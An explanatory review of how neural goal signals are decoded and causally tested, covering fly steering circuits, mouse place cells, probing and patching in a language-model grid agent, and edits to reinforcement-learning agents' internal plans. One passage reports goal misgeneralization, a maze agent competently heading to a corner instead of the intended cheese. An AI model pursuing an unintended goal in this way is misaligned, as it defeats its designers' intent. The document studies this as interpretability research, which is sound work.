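Earlier work had found that neurons called EPG cells act as the fly's compass. One patch of these cells is more active than the rest, and this "bump" of activity moves through the group as the fly turns. Mussells Pires and colleagues found a similar bump in FC2 cells, which form columns across the fan-shaped body, a structure in the middle of the brain.

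When a fly walks straight towards its goal, its heading and its goal direction are the same, so recordings of straight walking cannot show which of the two a bump follows. Over whole recordings, the position of the FC2 bump correlated with the position of the bar at 0.61, compared with 0.88 for the EPG bump. A decoder trained on FC2 activity might therefore have predicted the heading fairly well.

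To separate the two, the researchers made the bar jump by 90 degrees and held it there for two seconds, which looks to the fly as though something has rotated it. They analysed trials in which the fly then turned back to its old direction, since its goal had presumably stayed the same. The EPG bump moved by about 90 degrees, while the FC2 bump on average stayed where it was. The strict selection criteria kept only 7 per cent of trials, which came to 14 trials from five flies for the EPG cells and 17 from seven flies for the FC2 cells. Looser criteria that kept 59 per cent of trials gave much the same result.

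### From two directions to one turn

The two signals meet in 24 neurons called PFL3 cells. These cells connect to neurons that control turning, half of them on the left side of the brain and half on the right. Each column of the fan-shaped body supplies the same goal signal to one cell from each half, but the heading signals those two cells receive are shifted in opposite directions, by 67.5 degrees on average.

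Mussells Pires and colleagues model the firing rate of a PFL3 cell as

f(cos(H − H_pref) + d cos(G − G_pref))

where H is the heading, G is the goal, and H_pref and G_pref are the directions that excite the cell most. The goal input has a relative strength of d = 0.63. The function f converts the total input into spikes per second:

f(x) = 29.23 ln(1 + e^(2.17(x − 0.7)))

The model's response curve is almost flat for weak inputs and steep for strong ones. The researchers fitted the model's parameters to recordings from single cells. The model explained 95 per cent of the variance in the cells' average responses, but only about 30 per cent of the variance in their moment-to-moment firing.

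Across the columns, the heading input and the goal input each form a wave. Adding them gives another wave, which is highest when the two line up. If D is the angle between the shifted heading and the goal, the height of the combined wave is

√(1 + d² + 2d cos D)

Suppose the fly faces 30 degrees to the right of its goal. For the left cells, D is 67.5 − 30 = 37.5 degrees and the height is 1.55. For the right cells, D is 67.5 + 30 = 97.5 degrees and the height is 1.11. Applying f to each cell's input and adding up the outputs of the 12 cells on each side gives about 213 spikes per second on the left and 145 on the right. The fly turns towards the side with the larger total, so it turns left, towards its goal. The table repeats the calculation for other headings, assuming that the cells' preferred directions are evenly spaced, which is a little simpler than the real wiring.

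| Where the fly is facing | Left cells, total spikes per second | Right cells, total spikes per second | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the goal | 183 | 183 | None |
| 30° to the right of it | 213 | 145 | Left |
| 90° to the right of it | 222 | 84 | Left, more strongly |
| Directly away from it | 126 | 126 | None |

The bend in f is essential because, if firing rates were proportional to the input, the peaks and troughs of each wave would cancel in the total, and both sides would fire equally whatever the goal. Westeinde and colleagues found that the goal changed how strongly a cell's spiking depended on heading, but they did not see this effect in the cell's voltage, so the bend probably arises when the cell converts voltage into spikes.

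A linear read-out of FC2 activity alone could not steer the fly, because the same goal requires a left turn at one heading and a right turn at another. Averaged over all headings, the position of the FC2 bump does not predict which way the fly will turn. A researcher who looked only for that correlation could wrongly conclude that the fly does not use the signal.

Both groups measured activity at the ends of the PFL3 cells and found that the difference in activity between right and left varied with the fly's heading relative to its goal, roughly as the model predicts. In Mussells Pires and colleagues' recordings from ten flies, activity rose on one side about 100 milliseconds before the fly turned to that side. Westeinde and colleagues' recordings from 23 flies also included activity from another cell type, PFL2, although the pattern suggests that PFL3 cells dominated the signal.

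Real flies turn quickly when they face directly away from their goal, although the last row of the table implies that they would have no reason to turn. Westeinde and colleagues attribute this to the PFL2 cells, which are most active when the fly faces away from its goal. When they activated these cells in 12 flies, the flies turned, often in an unpredictable direction, and slowed down or stepped backwards. In their model, PFL2 activity amplifies any small difference between left and right.

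### Moving the goal signal

To test whether the FC2 bump guides the fly, Mussells Pires and colleagues moved it. In flies whose FC2 cells responded to laser light, they stimulated one of two places in the fan-shaped body for 30 seconds at a time. The places were about half the structure's width apart, which corresponds to a 173-degree difference in goal direction. In 16 flies, the average headings during stimulation at the two places differed by 166 degrees, which is about 0.96 on the recovery score from the previous section. Ten control flies without the light-sensitive protein showed no such shift.

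The prediction covered only the difference between the two headings, because the same position in the brain corresponds to different directions in different flies. The two stimulations alternated and corresponded to nearly opposite headings, so a laser that just made flies turn around might have produced a similar difference. It counts against this explanation that flies took longer to reach the predicted heading when they started further from it, whereas a fly that merely reversed would have left that heading if it was already there. Stimulating positions separated by other distances, in random order, would be a stronger test.

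Between stimulations, some FC2 columns stayed active whatever the fly was doing, possibly because the weaker laser light used for imaging was activating them too. The researchers left these periods out of their analysis.

They also stimulated PFL3 cells, which come one step later. Stimulating these cells on one side made flies turn to that side, while stimulating similar cells called PFL1 did not. PFL3 stimulation failed to produce the expected turn on 8 per cent of trials, so later stages may sometimes block the command.

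For the opposite test, the researchers trained flies to remember the direction of a wind after it stopped, using six directions in turn. They then used a toxin to block the output of roughly ten of the 24 PFL3 cells. These flies held between 0.55 and 1.33 fewer of the six directions than controls, depending on the experiment, about what the model predicts for a partial loss. The main difference appeared again in a repeat experiment, but two other genetic methods gave weaker effects that were not statistically significant. The treated flies were also slightly worse at facing the wind while it was blowing, but the difference in memory remained when the researchers compared only flies with similar errors during the wind.

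Silencing the EPG compass had a more selective effect. The flies still turned into the wind while it blew, but they could not keep heading that way after it stopped. Flies apparently need the compass to follow a remembered goal, but not to respond to wind they can feel.

### What a decoder would have missed

A decoder alone could have shown that FC2 activity contains the goal direction. The experiments also identify where that signal goes. PFL3 cells receive direct connections from the FC2 cells and connect directly to neurons that control turning. The model predicts how left and right activity should change with every combination of heading and goal, and measured curves of a different shape would have refuted it. The intervention tested a further prediction, that shifting the bump would shift the fly's heading by the same angle.

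The wiring alone was not enough to establish what each cell type does. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* (2021) suggested from a map of the connections that PFL3 cells direct turns and PFL2 cells direct forward walking. The later experiments confirmed this for PFL3, but activating PFL2 cells slowed forward walking and increased turning. In a transformer, the wiring is even less help in finding which components read a signal, because a great many later components can read from the same site.

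Different circuits can also produce the same transformation. *Emergent spatial goals in an integrative model of the insect central complex* (2023) reports that several patterns of connections, including one that does not match the fly's, produce a left–right difference that reflects the angle between heading and goal. This difference sets the speed of a turn in some models and the probability of turning in each direction in others.

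### Where the fly's goal comes from

The FC2 cells may pass the goal on without storing it. Mussells Pires and colleagues sometimes saw the bump of FC2 activity drift while the fly's longer-term goal seemed unchanged, and they suggest that the goal could be stored in the strengths of the connections to these cells. *Drosophila maintain a consistent navigational goal angle for days to weeks* (2025) makes storage in continuous activity seem even less likely, because the bump would have to last for days.

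It is also unclear how the fly settles on one goal. When Mussells Pires and colleagues stimulated some FC2 columns, activity in the others fell, so they proposed that FC2 cells inhibit one another to keep a single goal active. Nanni and Lee (2026), in *How the fly holds a single goal*, traced the connections behind this inhibition in one fly's brain. They found that the inhibition is almost entirely global, and concluded that it keeps a goal set elsewhere as one clean bump of activity but does not choose between competing goals. They based this conclusion on wiring alone, which had been misleading about the PFL2 cells.

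FC2 cells also seem to serve more than one task. According to *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila* (2026), when a fly has left a plume of odour, its FC2 activity signals the direction of the plume's edge before the fly turns back. Other cells may also carry goals, since Westeinde and colleagues count dozens of cell types in the fan-shaped body with a suitable anatomy. We know that FC2 activity can set the fly's direction, but not whether the fly depends on it, because neither 2024 study silenced the cells. *A framework for constructing insect steering circuits* (2026) says only that these neurons "appear to encode" the goal direction.

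Goal signals also share their final pathway to steering with other signals. *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila* (2025) finds that DNa02, a neuron that helps control turning and receives direct input from PFL3 cells, also receives steering signals driven by smell and temperature. A turn is therefore not always evidence that the fly is following a stored goal.

### Place cells at a reward location

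Place cells are neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular place. They are found in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation. *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior* (Robinson, Descamps and colleagues, 2020) tested whether these cells influence what a mouse does. Mice ran along a virtual track two metres long. To earn sugar water, they had to stay in a reward zone near the end for three seconds and lick at least three times. More than ten licks elsewhere ended the trial.

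The researchers found the place cells that were active in the reward zone, then used light to activate them when the mouse was about halfway along the track. On average, 15 of these cells responded. The mice licked more at that point, as they normally did in the reward zone (12 sessions with eight mice). Licking did not increase when the researchers activated place cells for the start of the track (nine sessions) or a larger number of non-place cells (ten sessions). The number of responding reward-zone cells explained 34 per cent of the variation in the effect between sessions, whereas the total number of cells activated, across all types of session, explained almost none.

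The stimulation reproduced only part of the normal behaviour, since the mice's average running speed did not detectably change. It also affected other place cells, some of which became less active and many of which later changed where on the track they fired. On average, the light caused weaker activity in individual cells than they showed naturally, so the effect did not require unnaturally strong firing.

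It is not clear whether the stimulated cells represented a location or a goal. If they had represented a goal, the mouse should have kept running towards the reward zone. Instead it licked on the spot, as though it had arrived. The results from the start-zone cells also suggest that the cells represented location. When the researchers activated start-zone cells in mice that were halfway along the track, the mice more often ran past the reward zone, as they might if they had underestimated how far they had come.

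However, the reward was always in the same place, so the experiment could not fully separate a signal for that place from a signal for the goal. Some hippocampal cells respond to the reward itself wherever it is, although Robinson and colleagues estimate that they activated only one or two of these per session. Place cells can also carry information about a goal. In *Hippocampal place cells have goal-oriented vector fields during navigation*, Ormond and O'Keefe (2022) found that rats' place cells fired more when the animals moved in certain directions, and that these directions converged near the goal and shifted when the goal moved. Moving the reward in the mouse experiment and stimulating the same cells again would help to show which signal they carry. If they represent the old location, mice that have learned the new one should stop licking when the cells are stimulated.

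The mouse experiment also doesn't identify which neurons read the goal signal, as the fly work does. Robinson and colleagues name several regions that might use it, including the nucleus accumbens, which is involved in seeking rewards. *A hippocampus-accumbens code guides goal-directed appetitive behavior* (2024) notes that researchers still know little about which of the hippocampus's output pathways carry which information to guide behaviour. The hippocampus may not always be necessary, either. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* (2023) reports that animals can take new routes to a familiar goal without it. Without a known reader, researchers have no equivalent of the PFL3 model to predict how much a mouse should lick, or where it should run, when a given set of place cells becomes active.

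## Goal location in a language-model agent on a grid

Researchers have a probe for the goal's location in the language model GPT-OSS-20B, but they have not found which parts of the model read that location, whereas in the fly they know both which cells carry the goal and which cells read it. Arghal and colleagues gave the model a task in which the prompt shows the whole grid as text, which is all the information it needs. The model picks one of four moves, and a program then sends it the updated grid. Sarti (2026), one of the researchers, said in a lab talk that each prompt starts afresh and doesn't include the model's earlier moves. Those moves therefore cannot bias both the decoded goal and the next action.

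The researchers tested the model on 300 grids, with ten runs on each. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floors to mazes. A move counts as optimal if it begins a shortest path to the goal. The model made optimal moves 97.3 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7 per cent on the largest. Every move was optimal on open floors, compared with 66.6 per cent in the densest mazes. Rotating, reflecting or transposing a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

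The researchers recorded activity at three formatting markers at the end of the prompt, after the grid and just before the model begins to reason. They recorded layers 7, 15 and 23, and used layer 15 for most of their results. They also recorded the same three markers after the reasoning. The probe takes this activity and the coordinates of one square, and estimates whether that square holds the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. Repeating this for every square produces a decoded map. The nonlinear probe has a hidden layer of 1,024 units.

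### What the decoded map gets right

The nonlinear probe labelled about 70 to 76 per cent of squares correctly, depending on the size of the grid. A fixed map that ignored the model's activity would do better. On an 11 by 11 grid, 40 of the 121 squares form the outer wall, and judging by the published results, an average grid has about 60 wall squares in all. A map with walls around the edge and open floor elsewhere would therefore be right on about 99 squares, or 82 per cent. The probe's overall accuracy is poor evidence that the activity contains a map.

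However, the probe often locates the goal, which the fixed map would never do. The table combines figures from Arghal and colleagues' conference poster. The third column is recall divided by precision, which gives the average number of squares that the probe labels as the goal.

| Grid size | Recall: true goal square labelled as goal | Precision: squares labelled as goal that are correct | Squares labelled as goal, per grid | Top guess exactly right |
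|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 99% | 30% | 3 | 80% |
| 9 × 9 | 93% | 18% | 5 | 52% |
| 11 × 11 | 83% | 15% | 6 | 37% |
| 13 × 13 | 94% | 9% | 10 | 40% |
| 15 × 15 | 87% | 7% | 12 | 20% |

The recall of 83 to 99 per cent depends on the probe labelling several squares as the goal. When the researchers took only the square with the highest goal probability, it was the goal on only a fifth of the largest grids, but it was less than two steps away on average. If goals were spread evenly inside the outer wall of a 15 by 15 grid, always guessing the centre would miss by about six and a half steps on average. So the activity contains the goal's rough location.

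Some of the blur probably comes from how the researchers trained the probe. Each grid has only one goal square, so they repeated examples of the rarer classes until every class was equally common. This makes the probe label squares as the goal far too often on a real grid. The model's representation may therefore be sharper than the decoded map.

The linear probe did much worse. The paper gives its accuracy as 39.1 per cent on 11 by 11 grids, although the poster shows 31.6 per cent for that size and 39.1 per cent for 15 by 15. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the grid nonlinearly, but the design of the linear probe could explain the result by itself. Its goal score for a square at (x, y) is

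a·r + bx + cy + constant

where r is the activity and a, b and c are fixed weights. The activity enters only through a·r, which is the same for every square. Moving the goal therefore raises or lowers the goal score of the whole grid at once, and never favours one square over another. Comparison with the scores for the other classes gives the probe a little more freedom, but it can hardly pick out a single square whose position changes from grid to grid, however the model stores that position.

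A fairer linear probe would predict the goal's row and column directly from the activity. The researchers took a similar approach to the walking distance to the goal. Before reasoning, the linear probe's average error was 3.40 steps, close to the nonlinear probe's 3.16. Part of that success may come from the size of the grid, which is related to the distance and which Sarti says the probes can decode almost perfectly.

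On 11 by 11 grids, the decoded map was 75 per cent accurate before the model reasoned and 60 per cent accurate afterwards. Nearly all of this drop came from open floor, where accuracy fell from 81 to 51 per cent, while accuracy on walls stayed at 68 per cent. Recall for the goal fell from 83 to 56 per cent and precision from 15 to 4 per cent, so the probe labelled about 14 squares as the goal instead of six.

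Meanwhile, the next move became easier to decode. Arghal and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the model's next ten moves from the same markers. The simplest predicted the first move correctly 45.5 per cent of the time before reasoning and 50.6 per cent after it, and the best reached 66.5 per cent after reasoning. The researchers suggest that the model shifts from representing its surroundings to choosing an action. The results fit this explanation, but the model could also stop encoding the goal at these markers because it can retrieve the goal from the prompt.

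The goal's location can be decoded from the markers, but it is unclear how much of that depends on what the model learned, because the probe results were not compared with a control task or an untrained network. There was also no test that separates the goal from the next move.

### Whether the agent shares the probe's errors

The researchers decoded a new map at every step, placed the agent and the goal on their most probable squares, and worked out which moves would be optimal on that map. On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map, compared with about 87 per cent on the true grid.

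Arghal and colleagues then looked at the moves that were wrong on the true grid. On average, 57.9 per cent of these were optimal on the decoded map, a figure they call recovery. Recovery ranged from 37.4 per cent in the densest mazes to 88.4 per cent on grids with few walls. They take this as a sign that many of the model's failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

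An appendix gives the opposite measure, reverse recovery: of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, the share that were optimal on the true grid. Reverse recovery was 86.6 per cent on the smallest grids and 61.1 per cent on the largest. Combining these percentages with the accuracies gives a rough breakdown of all the model's moves.

| The move was optimal on | 7 × 7 grids | 15 × 15 grids |
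|---|---|---|
| Both maps | 88.7% | 65.6% |
| The true grid only | 8.6% | 13.1% |
| The decoded map only | 1.3% | 12.8% |
| Neither | 1.4% | 8.5% |

The second and third rows are the most useful, because they contain the moves on which the maps disagree. On small grids, these moves fit the true grid nearly seven times as often as the decoded map. On the largest grids, they are evenly split. (The paper also lists an "agreement" figure, described as the share of moves that are optimal on both maps. This description must be wrong, because the figure for 7 by 7 grids is 91.5 per cent, while only 90.1 per cent of moves were optimal on the decoded map.)

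So on small grids the model mostly doesn't share the probe's errors. This is clearest on open floors, where the model never made a wrong move, even on the last steps before the goal, which require the goal's exact location. Yet 5.4 per cent of those moves were wrong on the decoded map. The model must have had more precise information than the probe extracted. That information could have come from the same markers, if the model extracts more from them than the probe does, or from the grid itself.

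Recovery needs a baseline before the more favourable result on large grids, an even split, can count as support for the decoded map. The probe misses roughly a third of wall squares. If the model overlooks one of the same walls and walks straight towards the goal, the move counts as recovered, even if the two errors are unrelated and the model took the goal's location from somewhere else. To find out how often this happens, a researcher could take the probe's errors from one grid, apply them to another of the same size and density, and calculate recovery again. Only recovery above this baseline would show that the model and the probe make the same mistakes.

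Some of the model's errors cannot come from the activity at the markers alone, because all ten runs on a grid start with the same activity there and the same decoded map. If the first move is right in seven runs and wrong in three, the difference must arise in the sampled reasoning. The researchers found that the model's choices became more variable on larger and denser grids, where it also made most of its mistakes.

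Arghal and colleagues suspected that a single best guess discards too much of the probe's output, so they repeated the comparison with the 3, 5 or 10 most probable squares for the agent and for the goal. The model's moves then fitted the decoded maps better than the true grid, at every grid size and density. They interpret this as the model planning under uncertainty about where things are.

Adding candidates makes more moves count as optimal, whatever the model represents. If the goal is three columns to the right of the agent, in the same row of an open floor, only "right" is optimal. If the squares just above and just below the goal are also candidates, "up" and "down" count as optimal too, and an agent moving at random would score 75 per cent instead of 25. The true grid in this comparison had only one agent square and one goal square. A matched baseline would give the true grid the same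 number of candidates, for example by adding the squares nearest to the real positions. Without that baseline, the top-k result is not evidence that the model uses the decoded goal.

### What the patching experiments could show

For patching experiments, the researchers made pairs of 7 by 7 grids in which the agent or the goal was in a different place and no move was optimal on both. They kept only pairs the model solved correctly without patching. They then copied activity from one run to the other at one of four sites: all the grid's squares, only the squares that differed, the markers before the reasoning, or the markers after it. In 456 runs with a single layer patched (7, 15 or 23), the model's action never changed.

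If the runs were divided evenly among the sites, layers and directions, each combination had 19 runs. A patch that changed the action 15 per cent of the time would have about a 5 per cent chance of never changing it in 19 runs. The result therefore rules out any one patch having a large effect on the action, but not a modest one. It also comes from the smallest grids, where only 1.3 per cent of the model's moves fitted the decoded map but not the true grid.

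Patching all layers at once changed the action, but the paper is inconsistent about where this worked. According to the main text, it worked only at the grid's squares or at the token immediately before the action. The appendix describes all-layer patching as "always effective" and includes the markers before the reasoning among the patched sites. The effect of patching those markers is the experiment's most important result for the goal probe, because the probe found the goal there. If patching them redirects the agent, then the agent uses some information at the markers; otherwise, it can act without whatever the probe found.

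The successes that both accounts agree on reveal little, because the network's design guarantees them. If a researcher patches, in every layer, the squares that differ between the two prompts, the output must match the donor's, apart from random sampling. The rest of the text is the same in both runs, so every later token reads activity that matches the donor run. Swapping every position in a layer guarantees the same result. Patching the squares has the same effect as editing the prompt, so its success shows only that the model reads the grid.

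The outcome is equally predictable at the token just before the action, where the last layer's activity directly determines the scores for the next word. Copying that activity from the donor run therefore reproduces the donor run's answer, regardless of how that run computed it.

The markers after the reasoning are not that token. According to *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, a discussion of the model's prompt format, another formatting marker follows them, and the model then has to write the opening of its answer before the action word. This may explain why patching layer 23 at these markers had no effect, even though it is the last or second-to-last layer. When the model writes the action, it can attend to its reasoning again.

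The researchers also ran a control in which the patch should not have changed the optimal action, and the action stayed the same in all 144 runs. This shows that patching did not generally disrupt the model. But a patch that had no effect at all would give the same result, so the control is informative only for patches that can change the action when the donor's goal requires a different one.

### How the goal could reach the action

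Arghal and colleagues conclude from the failed single-layer patches that the information is spread across layers. Later tokens can attend to the markers in every layer, so patching one layer leaves the original goal available in the layers before it. This would explain why the probe succeeds and the patches fail. If it is right, patching all layers at the markers before the reasoning should redirect the agent. The two accounts differ on this prediction.

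Alternatively, the model may bypass the markers and read the goal from the grid while it reasons. This would explain why patching the markers fails even in all layers, as the main text reports, and how the model can perform perfectly on open floors when the decoded map is imperfect. Sarti seems to favour a similar explanation. In the lab talk, Sarti said that probes can read information gathered at the end of a sequence but that it "cannot really be used causally", and that methods for tracing the sources of an answer more often point to where the information first appeared.

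A bypass can also explain why patching the grid's squares in a single layer failed. Replacing their activity in layer 7 leaves the earlier layers intact, and the model could still get the goal from those layers, where the letter that marks it is easy to find. Patching the first seven layers together, and then the remaining ones, would show which group the model uses.

The model may instead use its written reasoning to choose a move. The prompt explains the task with an example that gives the positions of the goal and the agent as coordinates, so the model may write down similar coordinates, work out a move and then copy that move into its answer. Once it has written down the move, it would no longer need the goal in its activity. This account fits the fall in the decoded map's accuracy after reasoning. It also fits the failure of the patches at the later markers, since those patches leave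 the written reasoning unchanged.

Researchers can check part of this without new experiments, because Project Telos' *Trace Viewer*, a web page from the same research group, displays the model's prompt and output for each step. They could count how often the reasoning includes coordinates for the goal and how often those coordinates are wrong, and check whether the move fits the written coordinates or the true ones. For example, the model might write that the goal is in column 5 when it is in column 6. If the probe had decoded column 5 before the reasoning began, the two errors probably share a source. If the probe had decoded column 7, the written error probably has a different source.

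### The verdict and the tests that would change it

Arghal and colleagues describe the model's actions as "broadly consistent" with its internal representations and leave establishing a causal link to future work. In their lay summary, they write that many poor choices are consistent with a mistaken internal picture of the world. In the abstract in their code repository, they make the stronger claim that the model acts as a goal-directed agent "through reliance on internal representations" of the grid. The published experiments don't support this stronger claim for the representations that the probe decodes.

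The goal's rough location can be decoded from the end of the prompt, but no experiment has yet shown that the model uses it there. On small grids, the behavioural comparison and the main text's account of the patching both suggest that the model gets the goal's location from the grid instead. On large grids, it is unclear whether the model uses the decoded location, because the decoded map fits more of the model's errors and nobody has tried patching.

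The quickest tests use only data that Arghal and colleagues have already published, including the trained probes and their predictions for the test runs. With these data, one could calculate recovery with mismatched errors, give the top-k comparison a proper baseline, and regress the model's moves on the decoded and true goals at steps where the two goals imply different moves. Each prompt should count once, even if several runs share it, because those runs all have the same decoded map.

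If the errors match more often than the baseline predicts, the next step is to patch the markers and the grid separately. In the table, "donor" means that the researcher copies activity in all layers from a run with a different goal, and "original" means that the researcher holds the activity at its unpatched values. The model then writes new reasoning.

| Grid's squares | Markers before reasoning | Destination if the model reads the markers | Destination if the model reads the grid |
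|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Donor | Donor's goal | Original goal |
| Donor | Original | Original goal | Donor's goal |

If the model reads both sites, it should reach each goal some of the time or stop in between, and the recovery score will measure how much each site contributes. The researcher has to repeat the patch at every step, because each step begins with a new prompt. The two grids should require the same first move but have different goals, so that copying the donor's next move isn't enough to reach the donor's goal. The test should include 13 by 13 and 15 by 15 grids. The researcher should sample the reasoning many times for each patch, since a patch might change how often the model chooses a move without changing its usual choice.

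To test whether the model takes its move from its written reasoning, the researcher can use the grid and the markers from the donor run but paste in the reasoning from the original run. If the model still makes the original move, the move comes from the written reasoning. The researcher can also make the model answer without reasoning. If patching the markers redirects the agent only in that case, the model can use the goal at that site but normally doesn't rely on it.

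A decoy would produce errors in a known direction. Arghal and colleagues put a key that opened nothing on the grid in one experiment. The model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards it. The researchers suspect that the model associates keys with progress because of the games in its training data. Sarti proposed probing the key's square to see whether the model represents it as a goal. If the probe labels the key as the goal more often on grids where the model tends to go for it, the representation and the behaviour share the same error. Patching the markers from a grid without a key should then make the detours rarer, provided that the model uses the goal information in them.

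## Goal and plan signals in agents trained by reinforcement

Swapping the activity of a single layer never changed a move by GPT-OSS-20B, but researchers have redirected several smaller agents by changing their internal activity. These smaller agents all learned by reinforcement, which rewarded them for the outcomes of their actions. The altered activity represented the location of a goal in one agent, a planned route in others, and everything the agent remembered about a maze in another.

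### The cheese and the corner

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) was one of the first of these studies. The network saw a maze from above and moved one square at a time towards a piece of cheese. An earlier group had trained it on mazes where the cheese was always within the 5 by 5 squares in the top right corner. When Mini and colleagues put the cheese elsewhere, the network usually went to it but sometimes headed for the corner instead. AI researchers use the term goal misgeneralization for cases like this, where an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that its designers did not intend.

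The choice between cheese and corner was partly predictable. The researchers looked at about 5,200 mazes in which the routes to the two places separate at a point they call the decision square. The network reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. A regression on three distances predicted the outcome correctly 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing "cheese". The network was more likely to go to the cheese when fewer steps separated it from the decision square. Being closer in a straight line also made the cheese a more likely destination, even after the researchers had accounted for the number of steps, although straight-line distance should not matter to an agent that has to walk around the walls.

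A probe for the cheese's location would therefore not be enough to predict where this agent will go. An agent's destination can also differ from its goal when the two have similar representations. The agent in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) heads for the nearest region whose internal representation resembles that of the goal, even when a shorter path leads to the goal.

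### Swapping and editing the cheese signal

A layer about halfway through the maze network has 128 channels. Each channel is a 16 by 16 map of activations that corresponds roughly to the maze, so the layer has 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues looked at the maps, rather than training a probe, and found 11 channels whose activity marked the cheese's location and moved when the cheese moved.

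They then swapped these channels between mazes. The swap changed the network's preferred action at the decision square in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the donor maze had its cheese in a different place, but in only 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. So the channels also carry a little information about other features of the maze.

It is hard to tell from the 40 per cent figure alone how much of the goal signal these channels carry. Moving the real cheese would not change the action in every maze either, because the new location may lie in the same direction, or the network may head for the corner in both cases. For comparison, we would need to know how often a real move changes the action at the same squares.

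In individual mazes, the swap had much the same effect as really moving the cheese. If the donor's cheese was near the top right corner, the network went to that location. If it was far from the corner, the network did not go there, just as it often does not go to real cheese far from the corner. This still counts as using the representation in the sense of the first section, because altering the signal has the same effect as really changing the goal, which for this network is sometimes no effect.

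A second test used random channels as a control and averaged the change in the network's action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes.

| Channels swapped | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese channels had a larger effect when the cheese was somewhere else. The numbers are small partly because the best move on many squares is the same wherever the cheese is. But about 70 per cent of the cheese channels' effect remained when the cheese had not moved, and Mini and colleagues acknowledge that this is weaker support than they would expect if the channels encoded only the cheese's location.

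They also wrote locations into the network by hand. In mazes without cheese, they set a single activation in channel 55 to a high value at the point corresponding to a chosen square, and the network often went to that part of the maze. They scored the edits by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the shortest path to the chosen square. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, this score averaged 0.647 with the single edit and 0.695 with edits to all 11 channels. These are probabilities per step, so an agent that takes each correct step with a probability of 0.647 would complete a ten-step path without a detour only 1.3 per cent of the time. At 0.695, it would do so 2.6 per cent of the time. The edits worked less well the further the chosen square was from the route to the corner.

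Editing ten more channels added little, which suggests that the channels largely duplicate one another. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than any edit, and Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other circuits for finding cheese. Everything later layers receive passes through this layer, so those circuits would have to draw on the other 117 channels. However, the edits may have been weaker only because one artificial peak differs from the activity real cheese produces. Copying the activity of the 11 channels from a run on the same maze with cheese on the chosen square would help distinguish these explanations. If that worked as well as real cheese, the 11 channels would be enough to produce the full effect.

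The researchers also calculated how the presence of cheese changes the activity of the whole layer. Subtracting this difference made the network much less likely to go to the cheese, and often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. The difference from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Adding the difference did not make the cheese more attractive, although a linear read-out would respond equally in both directions. Perhaps the network only registers that there is cheese at a location, so doubling the signal adds no information. Adding a similar difference for the top right corner drew the network towards the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the network away. Mini and colleagues could influence which of the two goals the network pursued, but they did not find out how it chooses between them.

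### Plans in a Sokoban agent

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, by Bush, Chung and colleagues, examines whether an agent plans how to push four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 board. The agent can always see the targets. It cannot pull boxes, so one bad push can make a puzzle unsolvable. Its network has three recurrent layers, each with 32 channels that form maps of the board, and runs three rounds of computation before every move.

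The researchers probed two variables for every square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either variable can also be "never". The linear probes used only the 32 activations at that square. In the last layer, their F1 scores for the agent's four directions were between 0.80 and 0.84 (F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1). Probes given the raw contents of the square scored zero for three directions and 0.23 for the fourth.

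That baseline is rather weak, because a single square of the board contains almost no information about a route, while the network's activity at that square can reflect the whole board. Probes that were also given the surrounding squares did better, but scored only 0.33 to 0.35, while probes given the same area of the network's last layer scored 0.87. Probes on earlier versions of the agent showed that scores improved during training, mostly in the first fifth, so the architecture alone does not account for them.

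The decoded plans became steadily more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation. Routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In one set of levels, the agent had to avoid blocking a corridor that had a box and a target at its far end. To solve at least half of these levels, it needed no extra steps standing still when the corridor was 2 squares long, and three when it was 14 squares long. This fits a search that spreads from square to square, which would need more time for longer corridors.

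The researchers also removed the agent from the board. The probes still decoded routes from boxes to targets, although nothing on the board could carry them out.

### Making the agent take the long way round

To test whether the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the network's activity at each square of the short route, and the direction for going the long way at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random directions of similar length. They ran the test on 200 levels with two paths for the agent and 200 with two paths for a box.

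| Layer | Agent's path, probe directions | Agent's path, random directions | Box's path, probe directions | Box's path, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

For the agent's path in layer 3, the five random directions did surprisingly well, succeeding in 27.8% of levels on average with a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points. At least one of them must therefore have succeeded in more than two thirds of the levels. Apparently, disturbing the short route can be enough to send the agent along the only other one. When the researchers left out the "never" directions, success fell much more for the agent's path than for the box's. The clearest evidence therefore comes from the boxes in layer 3, where the random directions almost never worked.

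Another test measured whether the intervention could improve the agent's play. The agent failed all 200 corridor levels unless it had extra computation time. Writing the first step of the right plan into its activity let it solve levels it would otherwise have failed. General disruption is less likely to explain a success than a detour.

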